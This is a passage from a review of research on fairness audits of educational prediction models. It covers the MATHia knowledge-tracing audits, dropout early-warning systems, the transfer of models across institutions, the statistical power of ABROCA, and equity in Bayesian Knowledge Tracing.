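Some audits have found almost no difference between groups, including two of software widely used in American schools. People who rely on these audits accept that models can be biased. Zambrano and colleagues, who provide the best evidence of near-equality, describe their result as a fairly positive one in a growing literature of negative examples.

### A mathematics tutor in 12 schools

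The researchers used a year of MATHia records, from 2021–22, from 12 middle and high schools in the district. The average student worked through 433 problems containing 1,425 steps. The researchers divided the students into four parts with a similar mix of groups, fitted the BKT parameters on three parts and predicted the answers of the fourth, repeating this until they had tested on every part. They capped the guessing parameter at 0.3 and the slipping parameter at 0.1, a common precaution against fitted values that make no sense as guesses or slips.

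They also audited a carelessness detector, which estimates whether a student who got a question wrong knew the skill. For each wrong answer, the researchers first used BKT and the student's next two answers on the same skill to calculate the probability that the student already knew it. If both later answers were right, the mistake was probably careless. Those answers aren't available yet when the detector runs during a lesson, so the researchers then trained a second model to reproduce the probabilities from what the student had done so far, such as time taken, hints requested and earlier errors. They judged the detector by its correlation with the BKT-based estimates, where 1 is perfect agreement. The best version, a random forest, reached 0.840 overall.

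| Group | Students | BKT, AUC | Carelessness, correlation | Carelessness, group left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 3,551 | 0.783 | 0.838 | 0.832 |
| Hispanic | 1,051 | 0.785 | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| White | 831 | 0.780 | 0.844 | 0.844 |
| Multiracial, not Hispanic | 273 | 0.779 | 0.848 | 0.850 |
| Asian | 132 | 0.769 | 0.836 | 0.840 |
| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander | 14 | 0.786 | 0.828 | 0.842 |
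| Economically disadvantaged | 4,191 | 0.783 | 0.841 | 0.831 |
| Not economically disadvantaged | 1,665 | 0.779 | 0.837 | 0.839 |
| English learners | 1,296 | 0.790 | 0.834 | 0.832 |
| Not English learners | 4,560 | 0.780 | 0.842 | 0.828 |
| Special needs | 838 | 0.788 | 0.834 | 0.835 |
| No special needs | 5,018 | 0.781 | 0.841 | 0.821 |

The largest BKT gap, 0.017, is between the 14 Pacific Islander students and the 132 Asian students, and is about as large as the uncertainty in either figure. Among groups with at least 800 students, the largest gap is 0.010, in favor of English learners. BKT also did slightly better for students with special needs. The carelessness detector did slightly worse for both groups, so the small differences have no consistent direction.

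Bias can also appear in a group defined by two characteristics, such as Black girls, even when it doesn't appear among Black students or girls as a whole. Zambrano and colleagues therefore combined race with each of the other categories and compared every combination that had at least ten students. The BKT results ranged from 0.767 for Asian students who were not learning English to 0.799 for Pacific Islander students without special needs, a group of only 12 students. The spread was 0.033. Results for combinations of the larger groups were within about 0.01 of the overall figure.

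The last column of the table reports the most demanding test, in which the researchers trained the carelessness detector without any members of a group and then tried it on that group. African American students made up 61% of the district, yet a detector trained only on other students matched the estimates for them almost as well as one whose training data included them (0.832 against 0.838). The largest loss was 0.020, for students without special needs, when the researchers trained the detector only on the 838 students with special needs. When they left out combinations of groups instead, the widest gap was 0.039, between the ten economically disadvantaged Pacific Islander students and the economically disadvantaged multiracial students.

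However, this test compares the detector's output with BKT's estimate of carelessness, and nobody checked whether the students really had been careless. If BKT's estimates of what some group of students knew were wrong, a detector that reproduced those errors would still score well. The BKT results avoid this problem because the researchers compared predictions with actual answers, but they didn't repeat the leave-one-group-out test for BKT.

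### Why a knowledge tracing model might work equally well

Because BKT works only from a student's answers, each new answer helps correct earlier errors. Suppose the software uses the algebra values given earlier for two students but starts one at a probability of 0.08 and the other at 0.30. If both answer every question correctly, their estimates differ by 26 points after one answer, 6 after two and less than 1 after three. A model that predicts graduation from a student's high school record receives no new answers that could correct its errors.

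MATHia's developers have also modified exercises that BKT predicted badly, and Zambrano and colleagues attribute part of the model's high accuracy to this work. A new product with untested exercises would not have the same advantage.

They offer two further explanations. With so much data, the training set probably already includes students much like any new one from the district. The students also shared a curriculum and a local environment because they all attended schools in one district, and this may have made their behavior more alike than their demographic categories suggest. If the second explanation is right, the finding of equal accuracy may not extend to students elsewhere.

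The main objection is that the fitted parameters may suit the largest groups best. The effect of a wrong starting value fades after a few answers, but the software applies a wrong learning rate after every answer. In this district, though, most students were African American and 72% were economically disadvantaged, so the groups that critics worry about had the most influence on the parameters. Because the researchers fitted the parameters to the district's own records, the audit can't show how the same students would fare with values fitted mainly to wealthier White students elsewhere.

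If shared parameters serve a minority badly, as the objection holds, a model trained on that group alone should do better. Anderson and colleagues tested this in *Assessing the Fairness of Graduation Predictions* by training each kind of model on all students together and then on each group separately. Separate models brought no appreciable gain for any group. With logistic regression, the AUC for African American students was 0.830 under the shared model and 0.805 under their own. For Asian students it was 0.766 and 0.710, the only difference in the study larger than the margin of error. The separate models had far fewer students to learn from, which may have offset any benefit from a closer fit. Even so, a college that split its data this way would have made its predictions slightly worse. Nobody in these studies made the same comparison with BKT, and Stinar and colleagues reach a different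 conclusion about MATHia.

### Dropout, graduation and course grades

The largest study supporting this case is *Machine-Learned School Dropout Early Warning at Scale* (Christie, Jarratt and colleagues, 2019). It describes an at-risk prediction system that the researchers' employer, the student-records company Infinite Campus, offers in 32 states. The system calculates a daily risk score for students in grades 6 to 12 from about 70 inputs, such as attendance, grades, discipline and changes of address, along with averages for the student's school, district and ZIP code. The team had 6.4 million records, each covering one student for one year, and kept half for testing. The overall AUC was 0.941, far higher than for most of the college models.

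| Group | Share with a bad outcome | AUC | At-risk students caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 13% | 0.937 | 69% |
| Black | 27% | 0.940 | 78% |
| Hispanic | 21% | 0.925 | 73% |
| Asian | 7% | 0.927 | 62% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 28% | 0.927 | 77% |
| Free school meals | 25% | 0.919 | 74% |
| Reduced-price meals | 13% | 0.920 | 65% |
| Full-price meals | 10% | 0.942 | 69% |

Christie and colleagues report consistent predictive quality across protected groups. AUCs for different racial groups are within 0.015 of each other, but the AUC for students on free meals is 0.023 lower than for students who pay full price. This gap is as large as the one on Eedi that Dang and colleagues called bias, and in the same direction. With about 3.2 million test records, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

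The last column reverses the order for free and full-price meals. To calculate it, the team flagged as many students in each group as were actually at risk in that group. This makes at-risk students easier to catch in groups where a larger share of students are at risk. Flagging at random would catch 27% of at-risk Black students but only 13% of at-risk White students. In practice, a counselor works down one list rather than using a separate cutoff for each race. Christie and colleagues don't report how many students from each group the system would miss or wrongly flag under a shared cutoff, or whether a given score means the same risk for each group. In Virginia, Bird and colleagues found small AUC gaps alongside a substantial calibration problem, and the same could be true here.

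The test was also easier than real use in a school, because the team used records of complete school years, while counselors see scores based on partial years. In Virginia, the bias was worst when the model had the least data. The team also left out students who had transferred to schools outside the company's system, because it didn't know whether they had graduated. The "bad outcome" includes expulsion and being held back a year as well as dropping out, so it may contain the kind of disciplinary bias that Baker and Hawn describe.

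Švábenský, Verger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in Models for Predicting Academic Performance of Filipino Students*, expected to find bias but found none. They studied 5,986 students at a large university near Manila who took all their courses online during the pandemic, from wherever they lived. Internet access and income vary widely across the Philippines, so a model that relies on online activity might be less accurate for students with poor connections. The researchers turned 48.7 million records of that activity into 27 inputs, such as the number of files a student had opened and the time between visits. They used these to predict whether each mark on an assignment or quiz would fall below the average.

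Their best model, another random forest, had an AUC of 0.75 for the 4,816 students in the Manila area and between 0.74 and 0.77 for students elsewhere on Luzon, in the Visayas, in Mindanao and abroad. The team also used MADD, which compares the distribution of predicted probabilities in one group with that of everyone else. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for entirely different ones. MADD was 0.14 for the Manila area, 0.17 for the rest of Luzon, 0.31 for both Mindanao and the Visayas, and 0.55 for students abroad.

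Švábenský and colleagues think the high figure for students abroad reflects their small number, 49. MADD was also higher for the 131 students in the Visayas and the 138 in Mindanao than for the 580 in the rest of Luzon, which supports that reading. A more important reason for the near-equality may be that marks were distributed similarly in every region. Most of the conflicts described earlier arise when groups have different base rates, and here the base rates barely differed. All these students had also been admitted to the same university, so the result gives little reassurance about young people in poorer regions who never enrolled there.

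The graduation study by Anderson and colleagues also partly supports this case. Most of their comparisons found no statistically significant difference in error rates, and the differences that existed were generally under five percentage points. The most consistent difference was a miss rate 2.9 to 4.3 points higher for White students, and Anderson and colleagues consider a miss the more harmful error.

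However, the gaps in their AUC are larger than the gaps in their error rates. For logistic regression trained on all students, the AUC was 0.830 for African American students, 0.819 for Hispanic students, 0.802 for White students and 0.766 for Asian students. This range of 0.064 is nearly four times the largest gap between racial groups in the MATHia audit. The model ranked African American and Hispanic students more accurately than White students. That contradicts the claim that models serve disadvantaged students worse, but it doesn't show that the models served everyone equally.

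### Models used in new places and later years

Many schools can't build their own models, so they buy one that a vendor trained on other students. If group differences are small only when a model is trained on local data, they may not stay small when it is used at another school. *When the Past Misleads* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of change that can cause problems. In a covariate shift, the students are different, such as when more of them have low high school grades. In a concept shift, the same information relates differently to the outcome. For example, a C average might predict dropout at one college but be normal among graduates of another.

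In *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models* (Gardner, Yu and colleagues, 2023), four American public universities each trained a model to predict whether first-year students would return the following fall, then exchanged the models but no student data. In three of the 12 cases where a university used a single borrowed model, the AUC was significantly lower than with its own, by 0.057 to 0.094. But when each university averaged the predictions of the other three universities' models, the results did not differ significantly from those of its own model.

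The team measured fairness by splitting students into four groups, by sex and by whether they belonged to an underrepresented racial or ethnic minority, and taking the difference between the highest and lowest group AUC. Borrowing models did not change this gap by a statistically detectable amount, and the team concluded that sharing models need not make predictions less fair.

With locally trained models, the gap in AUC between the best and worst of four groups was 0.121, 0.140, 0.311 and 0.321 at the four universities, which is not small. Part of this is noise, since the gap can never be negative and chance tends to enlarge it. At the university with the largest gap, only about 2% of first-year students left, so each group's AUC depended on very few people. The same noise makes it hard to tell whether using a model from another university changed the gap. At that university, one borrowed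 model raised it from 0.321 to 0.492, but even this increase could still be due to chance. In 17 of the 24 combinations of university and model, the group with the lowest AUC was women who did not belong to an underrepresented minority. Gardner, Yu and colleagues thus provide some evidence that models can work at other universities, but no evidence that they predict equally well for all groups.

In *Towards Fair and Privacy-Aware Transfer Learning for Educational Predictive Modeling*, Yao, Cortez and Yu (2025) studied a larger and more varied set of institutions and reported less reassuring results. They used records of more than 800,000 students at four research universities and 23 community colleges, and tested the models only at the community colleges. When a college used an outside model without adapting it, both accuracy and fairness got worse. Public information about the institutions,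 such as their costs, completion rates and student demographics, helped to predict how much accuracy would fall.

Yu worked on both studies, so the difference between them is probably not simply a disagreement between rival groups of researchers. Yao and colleagues note that the earlier team had not tried its methods at community colleges, whose students are more often poor and more likely to drop out. They consider the earlier results promising for institutions that are fairly similar to one another. The larger number of colleges may also have made changes easier to detect.

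If disparities come from differences between student populations, they should shrink when developers adjust for those differences. Luzan and Brooks (2024), in *Evaluation of the Instance Weighting Strategy for Transfer Learning*, weighted students at the original institution according to the characteristics of students at the new one. The model then fitted better for every demographic group they considered, and the disparity decreased. Yao and colleagues object that this method requires data from both institutions, which privacy rules often prevent institutions from sharing.

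Results across countries are also mixed. A 2021 study by Li and colleagues produced the finding, described earlier, that an exam model trained on American data did less well in poorer countries. Švábenský and colleagues cite research in the United States, Costa Rica and the Philippines in which models worked better for students from the country that supplied the training data. However, Zambrano and colleagues report that carelessness detectors trained in either the Philippines or the United States agreed well with the estimates for students in the other country. Taking longer over a question or asking for a hint may mean much the same thing in both places, whereas the link between a student's background and achievement depends more on the local school system.

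There is less evidence about change over time. Gardner, Yu and colleagues trained their models on earlier students and tested them on students who started in fall 2019, as did Yao and colleagues. Both teams excluded later years because of the pandemic. The audits of MATHia and of the university in the Philippines used records from 2021 and 2022, but the researchers trained and tested those models on data from the same period.

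## The case that most studies are too small to tell

Every audit uses a sample of students, so chance explains part of any gap it finds. Some researchers argue that in many published audits, chance could explain the whole gap or have hidden a real one. Conrad Borchers of Carnegie Mellon University has made this case in the most detail, first with Ryan Baker and then alone. Both papers concern ABROCA, which chance distorts in a particular way.

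### How chance inflates ABROCA

Suppose a model ranks men and women equally well, and 100 researchers each audit it on a different sample. Some of their AUC differences will favor men and some will favor women, and the average will be close to zero. Their ABROCAs will average above zero, because ABROCA is the total area between the two groups' ROC curves, regardless of which curve is higher.

When two groups have the same true ROC curve, sampling error can only raise ABROCA above its true value of zero, because two curves estimated from finite samples almost never coincide. Even if the two AUCs match exactly, the estimated curves will cross each other and ABROCA will be above zero.

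Borchers and Baker measured the effect by simulating two groups for which a model had the same true AUC, 0.8. They drew one score for each student, from a bell curve centered on 0 for students without the outcome and from an identical curve centered about 1.19 higher for students with it. That separation produces an AUC of 0.8. Half the students belonged to each group, and half had the outcome. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to a random 80% of the students and computed ABROCA on its predictions for the other 20%. They repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size.

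In the simulations, the true ABROCA was always zero, but the median measured ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 students in the test set, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. With 100 students, only about one simulated audit in 40 produced a value below 0.03.

In a test set of 100, about 25 students in each group have the outcome. Each of them raises their group's ROC curve by 0.04, so the curves rise in large steps and two groups' curves rarely match. Sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, and the three medians roughly fit that rule. If the rule continues to hold, an audit would need between 6,000 and 9,000 test students to bring the chance level down to 0.01.

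Chance adds more to the measured gap between groups when the outcome or one of the groups is rare, and most when both are. Borchers and Baker tried splits of 90 to 10. If both group and outcome are split this way in a test set of 1,000 students, the smaller group has 100 students and perhaps ten of them drop out, so its ROC curve rises in only ten steps. Many audits of dropout among minority students have similar splits.

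When Borchers and Baker gave the groups different true AUCs, ABROCA approached the difference between the AUCs as the samples grew. Its advantage over subtracting AUCs is that it detects differences between ROC curves that cross, but curves cross by chance most often when the AUCs are close. In small studies, ABROCA is therefore least reliable in the cases Gardner and colleagues designed it for.

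These simulations had bell-shaped scores, no missing records and no true crossings. Real data are messier, so the medians are only a rough guide to the chance level in an actual audit.

### Reading a published figure against chance

In *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems*, Le Quy, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) compared seven measures on five public datasets. One dataset covered 3,404 American students who took PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, in 2009. The models predicted whether a student's reading score would be high or low, with 500 as the cutoff, and the researchers compared results for girls and boys. They trained each model on 70% of the students and tested it once on the rest, about 1,020 students. ABROCA was 0.033 for naive Bayes, a simple probability model, and 0.022 for a neural network.

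This test set is about as large as the biggest of the three simulated ones above, and the outcome was split fairly evenly, at 57% to 43%, so the chance level is around 0.03. A perfectly fair model would score 0.033 or more in a large share of such audits, and the neural network scored lower than a typical fair model would. If anything, 0.03 is too low a benchmark, because these models were right only about two-thirds of the time and less accurate models have noisier ROC curves.

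Neither figure is evidence of bias, but a model with a true gap of a few hundredths could easily produce them, so they aren't evidence of fairness either. A third model, a support vector machine, had an ABROCA of 0.084, nearly three times the chance level. That gap might be real, but the team reported no test or interval to help a reader decide.

Another of their datasets had 131 students from three colleges in India, which left about 40 for testing. The published accuracy figures imply that only four of them, two men and two women, were in the less common grade category. One student's score could therefore change the AUC for that student's gender by as much as 0.5. ABROCA, which the paper reports to four decimal places, ranged from 0.03 to 0.21 across the six models.

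### A test for ABROCA and what it can detect

Gardner and colleagues expected that researchers could derive significance tests for ABROCA from the known properties of ROC curves, but did not do so in their paper. In *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers checked whether ABROCA values from simulated fair models follow any of the distributions that standard tests rely on. The normal, t and F distributions did not fit. The Weibull distribution, often used for lopsided data, came closest but fit poorly at the extremes, including the upper extreme, which determines whether a value counts as surprisingly high.

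Borchers therefore proposes a permutation test, which works out the chance level from the audit's own data:

1. Compute ABROCA on the test set using the students' real groups.
2. Shuffle the group labels among the students at random, leaving each student's score and outcome unchanged, and compute ABROCA again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Find the share of shuffled values that exceed the real one. This share is the p-value, and by convention a gap is statistically significant if it is below 0.05.

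If group membership is unrelated to how the model performs, the real labels are no different from another shuffle, and their ABROCA should fall among the values from the shuffled labels.

The method can flag bias too readily when base rates differ. Suppose 5% of a small group drops out, compared with 20% of everyone else. Shuffling the group labels gives the small group about four times as many dropouts as it really has, which makes its curve smoother and the estimated chance level too low. An auditor can avoid most of this problem by shuffling the labels separately among the dropouts and among the other students.

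A test can also miss a real gap. Its power is the probability that it detects a gap of a given size, and researchers usually want at least 0.8. Borchers simulated test sets of 100 to 2,000 students with true AUC gaps from 0.02 to 0.2. With 1,000 students, half in each group, power reached 0.8 only when the gap was 0.1 or more. For a gap of 0.05, power was still well below 0.8 with 2,000 students. When either the groups or the outcomes were split 90 to 10, even a gap of 0.1 was hard to detect with 2,000 students.

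Most of the gaps in dispute are much smaller than that. The number of students needed to detect a gap grows roughly with the inverse square of its size, so if 1,000 students are just enough to detect a gap of 0.1, detecting a gap of 0.02 takes about 25,000.

Borchers writes that test sets in higher education rarely exceed 2,000 cases, but cites only two papers for this, and one of them, the MATHia audit, studied middle and high schools. Without a count across the field, the claim that most studies are too small is plausible but unproven. Some studies are clearly large enough. The audits of Virginia's colleges and of the Infinite Campus warning system used millions of records, so chance can't explain an overall AUC gap of 0.02 in them. More data won't settle whether a gap of that size matters.

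A power calculation requires choosing the smallest gap worth detecting. Borchers leaves that choice to practitioners and policy-makers, who would have to weigh how much harm a wrong prediction does.

### Bias that isn't there and parity that isn't there

In a small study, auditors are likely to report bias that doesn't exist if they look only at the raw ABROCA, and to miss real bias if they rely on a significance test. Borchers suggests this could explain some of the conflict between published audits, since two teams could reach opposite verdicts on equally fair models because their samples differed.

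Other measures are also unreliable when groups are small. Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2025), in *Bias or Insufficient Sample Size?*, simulated a classifier that made mistakes at the same rate in two groups. In one setting, 30% of students were positive cases and the classifier was wrong 10% of the time. When the smaller group had ten of the 1,000 students, the gap in false positive rates ranged from −0.115 to 0.188 in the middle 90% of simulations. Ranges were generally about 0.3 wide for a group of ten and about 0.05 wide for a group of 500. When only 5% of students were positive cases, the gap in false negative rates for a group of ten ranged from −0.12 to 0.90, because a group that small may contain a single positive case, which makes its false negative rate either 0% or 100%.

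Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* that sample size alone biases common classification measures, which is a particular problem when one group is much larger than the other.

*Beyond “Biased or Not”* (2026), a longer version of Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi's study, adds simulations of AUC. With a true AUC of 0.9 in both groups, 10% positive cases and a smaller group of ten, the difference in AUC between the groups ranged from −0.339 to 0.121. The range is lopsided because an AUC of 0.9 can rise by only 0.1 but fall much further. A large gap that appears by chance is therefore more likely to suggest bias against the small group than in its favor.

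Choi and colleagues use the MATHia audit as an example of the problem. Zambrano and colleagues concluded that there was no particular bias because the largest AUC gap between combined groups was 0.033, but they gave no interval for it and included groups with as few as ten students. The criticism is fair for those small groups, where the audit could have missed a substantial gap. It is much weaker for the groups with 800 or more students, where each student supplied hundreds of answers and the gaps were at most 0.010. If the 0.033 is mostly noise, that fits a finding of near-equality better than one of bias.

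To show what an audit should report, Choi and colleagues predicted graduation for 3,630 college students with a logistic regression on seven inputs, such as admission grade and parents' jobs. The AUC was 0.722 for women and 0.690 for men. To see how much this gap might vary by chance, they used bootstrapping, recomputing it on thousands of random samples drawn from the same students with repeats allowed. The gap of 0.032 had a 95% interval from −0.004 to 0.069. The false positive rate, meaning the share of dropouts the model predicted would graduate, was 68% for women and 62% for men. The interval for that difference ran from 3 points higher for men to 15 points higher for women.

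Both intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with a fair model. They are also compatible with an AUC gap three times as large as the one on Eedi. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because each bootstrap sample had 3,630 students, but the AUCs came from only the 30% set aside for testing. An interval that reflected the size of the test set would be nearly twice as wide.

### Remedies

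Choi and colleagues prefer intervals to p-values. A p-value above 0.05 from a small group often means only that the group was small, but readers tend to take it as proof of fairness. A wide interval makes the uncertainty obvious. They also object to classifying algorithms as "biased" or "not biased", because they believe no useful educational algorithm is entirely free of bias. They recommend that auditors estimate how much bias there is. The simulations don't establish that every useful educational algorithm is biased, but the recommendation is sound even without that claim.

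Bootstrap intervals work well for a difference in AUC, which can be positive or negative, but badly for an ABROCA near zero. Resampling adds noise to the sampling noise already in the data, and both push ABROCA upwards, so the interval for a fair model can lie entirely above zero. An auditor who wants to know whether ABROCA exceeds its chance level needs the permutation test.

Knowledge tracing adds a complication, because each student supplies many answers and a student's answers resemble one another. If $n$ students give $m$ answers each, and the correlation between answers from the same student is $\rho$, a standard approximation for the number of independent answers they are worth is

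$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If 100 students each give 100 answers, and answers from the same student have a correlation of 0.1, the 10,000 answers carry about as much information as 917 independent ones. Shuffling group labels answer by answer treats all 10,000 as independent, so the chance level comes out too low and the test reports too much bias. The auditor should instead shuffle labels by student, keeping each student's answers together, and resample whole students when bootstrapping.

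Audits also tend to run many tests, one for each combination of group, model and dataset. With 20 independent tests of a fair model, the probability that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 64%. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction ranks the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position $k$ with $0.05k/m$ instead of 0.05. These lower thresholds require many shuffles. The real labels usually count as one of the arrangements, so 200 shuffles can't give a p-value below about 0.005. If only one of 40 tests is to be significant, its p-value must be below 0.00125. Dang and colleagues shuffled by student and applied this correction to their audit of deep knowledge tracing.

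A better test can increase power somewhat without more students. *FairTree* (2026) compared two tests for a difference in prediction error between groups, using simulated samples of 500. A permutation test had low power regardless of the minority's size, while a fluctuation test, which checks for systematic shifts in the errors, still had high power when the minority was 20% of the sample. Borchers's permutation test for ABROCA is a different test and may have more or less power.

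Some groups are too small for any result to be statistically significant. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates how extreme a model's predictions for a group must be before an auditor can call them unequal. For example, if a model flags 40% of all students, it will flag all three members of a group of three by chance 6.4% of the time, so even that result would not reach the 5% level. Borchers recommends pooling data from several institutions. Choi and colleagues also want larger groups, but warn that collecting more data on marginalized students means monitoring them more closely and may reduce their privacy.

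A college with an inconclusive audit still has to decide what to do about its model. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) lists the options as correcting the model, monitoring it, collecting more data or taking no action. It argues that the choice should depend on the setting and the strength of the evidence as well as the size of the gap.

### ABROCA as a way to find where to look

Defenders of ABROCA can reply that it was never meant to settle whether a model is biased. Gardner and colleagues called their approach exploratory and presented it as a way to find possible problems that need closer study. Borchers and Baker accept this use but warn against treating ABROCA as a measure of how biased a model is.

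If a college ranks its courses or student groups by ABROCA, chance will tend to put small ones at the top even when the model is equally fair to all of them. Some of the largest gaps Gardner and colleagues found were in online courses where nearly all the students were men. Chance would produce some of that pattern, because those courses had few women. It probably doesn't explain the overall averages of 0.018 to 0.035, since the courses averaged about 25,000 test students each. To use ABROCA for screening, an auditor would have to compare each course with the chance level for its own size and mix of students, then recheck the ones that stand out using a new intake of students.

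## The case that equal accuracy is the wrong test

The audits described so far judge a model by its predictions. Some researchers argue instead that a tutor is fair when every student reaches mastery with neither too little practice nor too much, and that equal prediction accuracy does not guarantee this.

The problem dates back to the introduction of BKT, when Corbett and Anderson noticed that the model's parameters were too low for above-average students and too high for below-average ones. The weaker students got more exercises than the stronger ones, but fewer than they needed, and did worse on a test than the model predicted. Corbett and Anderson then adjusted the parameters to each student's error rate, which improved the predictions. In later experiments with the adjusted version, weaker students still tended to score lower, although the model predicted that nearly everyone had mastered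 the material. Doroudi and Brunskill (2019) reinterpreted these findings as a problem of equity in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*.

### One set of answers, two learning rates

Suppose a skill has an initial knowledge of 0.2, a guessing rate of 0.2 and a slipping rate of 0.1. The software uses a learning rate of 0.25, fitted to all students together. One student, whose true learning rate is only 0.05, answers right, wrong, right, right. The BKT equations give these estimates, with figures rounded:

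| Learning rate | Answer | After the answer | After the learning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 0.25 | Right | 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.16) = 0.529 | 0.529 + 0.471 × 0.25 = 0.647 |
| | Wrong | 0.0647 / (0.0647 + 0.2824) = 0.186 | 0.186 + 0.814 × 0.25 = 0.390 |
| | Right | 0.3508 / (0.3508 + 0.1220) = 0.742 | 0.742 + 0.258 × 0.25 = 0.806 |
| | Right | 0.7258 / (0.7258 + 0.0387) = 0.949 | 0.949 + 0.051 × 0.25 = 0.962 |
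| True, 0.05 | Right | 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.16) = 0.529 | 0.529 + 0.471 × 0.05 = 0.553 |
| | Wrong | 0.0553 / (0.0553 + 0.3576) = 0.134 | 0.134 + 0.866 × 0.05 = 0.177 |
| | Right | 0.1595 / (0.1595 + 0.1646) = 0.492 | 0.492 + 0.508 × 0.05 = 0.518 |
| | Right | 0.4658 / (0.4658 + 0.0965) = 0.828 | 0.828 + 0.172 × 0.05 = 0.837 |

The pooled estimate ends at 0.96, so practice stops if the threshold is 0.95. The correct estimate for slow learners is 0.84. About one in six slow learners who give these four answers does not know the skill, whereas the pooled estimate implies about one in 26. One more right answer would have raised the correct estimate to 0.96 too.

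The error looks smaller to an auditor who checks only predicted answers. The pooled model gives this student an 87% chance of answering the next question correctly, when the true figure is 79%. The gap is smaller because students who know the skill sometimes slip, and students who don't sometimes guess correctly. AUC might not reflect the error at all, because it depends only on how the predictions rank, while the decision to stop depends on whether the mastery estimate has passed 0.95.

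### What a pooled model does to fast and slow learners

Doroudi and Brunskill call an outcome equitable when students from different backgrounds end up with the same level of knowledge, however long that takes. A tutor could meet this standard by giving every student endless exercises, so they also count superfluous practice, meaning exercises students do after learning the skill. They present the definition as a value judgment that others may dispute.

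The researchers simulated two kinds of student who differ only in their learning rates. At each exercise, fast learners have a 30% chance of learning the skill and slow learners have a 5% chance. No student knows the skill at the start, and all have guessing and slipping rates of 20%. The slow learners stand in for students with disadvantages such as limited access to good teaching. The researchers fitted a single BKT model to a mixed group of 200 students and got a learning rate of 9.6%, between the two true rates. They then used the model to decide when 5,000 learners of each kind should stop practicing, and compared it with other stopping rules.

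| Rule for stopping | Slow learners without the skill | Their superfluous exercises | Fast learners without the skill | Their superfluous exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled BKT model | 5.5% | 5.0 | 0.3% | 5.1 |
| Each group's true BKT model | 3.0% | 5.6 | 2.0% | 3.3 |
| Three right answers in a row | 10.3% | 4.4 | 0.9% | 4.4 |
| Five right answers in a row | 0.4% | 9.9 | 0.02% | 9.8 |

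The pooled model left 5.5% of slow learners without the skill, compared with 0.3% of fast learners. That was still far more equitable than giving everyone the same number of exercises, which would have required about 46 unnecessary exercises per student to make the gap this small. The rule of three right answers in a row, which the ASSISTments platform has used, produced a larger gap than BKT.

With a threshold of 0.95, about 5% of students are expected to move on without having learned the skill. The slow learners therefore did nearly as well as the threshold implies, and the fast learners did considerably better. Doroudi and Brunskill point out that small failures can still add up because later topics build on earlier ones. If a course had ten such skills and the chances were independent, a slow learner would have a 57% chance of learning all ten, compared with 97% for a fast learner.

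With the right parameters for each group, the gap fell from 5.2 percentage points to 1. The researchers don't consider the remaining point systematic, because at some learning rates slow learners do slightly better. But part of the improvement came from more fast learners missing the skill, though they also did about two fewer superfluous exercises each. In *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026) call a change "levelling down" if it narrows a gap while lowering the average result of at least one group. Giving each group its own parameters meets that definition here. A school more concerned about missed skills than lost time could raise the threshold instead, but everyone would then do more superfluous practice.

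### When the model misdescribes learning

Individual parameters can't fix a model that has the wrong idea of how students learn. BKT treats learning as a switch, but a student may improve gradually. The additive factor model describes gradual improvement:

$$P(\text{right on exercise } i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta+\gamma i)}}$$

Here $\theta$ combines the student's ability with the difficulty of the skill, and $\gamma$ is the learning rate. Doroudi and Brunskill simulated students who learn this way, with $\gamma$ set to 0.05 for slow learners and 0.1 for fast ones. An average student began with about a 12% chance of answering correctly. They then used BKT to determine when these students should stop practicing.

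When the pooled BKT model classified a skill as mastered, slow learners had a 49% chance of answering the next question correctly and fast learners had a 60% chance. Fitting BKT separately to each group lowered these chances to 45% and 56%. The gap remained at 11 points, and both groups finished practice slightly weaker than under the pooled model.

The fitted slipping rates, between 0.41 and 0.45, explain why mastery came so early. When students learn a skill gradually, they get about half the questions right at the halfway point. BKT has no halfway state, so fitting it to such answers gives a high slipping rate for students who know the skill. Students then count as having mastered the skill when they are right only a little more than half the time. The developers of a real tutor would probably reject those values. Zambrano and colleagues capped slipping at 0.1 in their audit of MATHia.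 The 11-point gap may therefore be specific to models without such a cap, though a cap doesn't make BKT's account of learning correct.

Doroudi and Brunskill also used the additive model itself to decide when to stop practice, re-estimating each student's ability and learning rate after every answer. Both groups then had about a 96% chance of answering correctly at mastery. When the researchers tried the same method on the earlier students, who learn a skill all at once, almost everyone learned it. But the method protected slow learners by keeping them in practice for a long time. They did 19 unnecessary exercises on average, and fast learners did 10.

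### A tutor that learns each student's parameters

Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla (2022), in *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, made students' time part of the definition of equity. They started from two principles of medical ethics, doing the best for people and doing no harm. A tutoring policy $\pi$ is a rule that chooses the next exercise or stops. For student $s$, $L^s(\pi)$ is the expected number of skills learned by the end and $T^s(\pi)$ is the expected number of exercises. With $K$ skills to teach, the policy is equitable for that student if

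$$L^s(\pi)=K \quad\text{and}\quad T^s(\pi)=\min_{\pi':\,L^s(\pi')=K} T^s(\pi')$$

A tutor is equitable if every student learns everything in the fewest exercises possible for them. No real tutor can achieve this, because that would require knowing in advance how each student learns. The definition can still be used to rank two tutors that teach the same skills, since no student takes longer with the more equitable one.

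This is a demanding standard for good tutoring, but it isn't quite what people usually mean by equity. A tutor that gave every student ten unnecessary exercises would fail it while treating everyone alike. Doroudi and Brunskill's definition is closer to the usual concern that some groups fall behind.

To get nearer to their ideal, Tschiatschek and colleagues proposed Bayesian-Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, or B²KT. It starts with several possible sets of BKT parameters, $\theta$, for each student and shifts weight towards the ones that best explain the student's answers so far, $D$:

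$$P(\text{knows the skill} \mid D) = \sum_{\theta} P(\text{knows the skill} \mid \theta, D)\;P(\theta \mid D)$$

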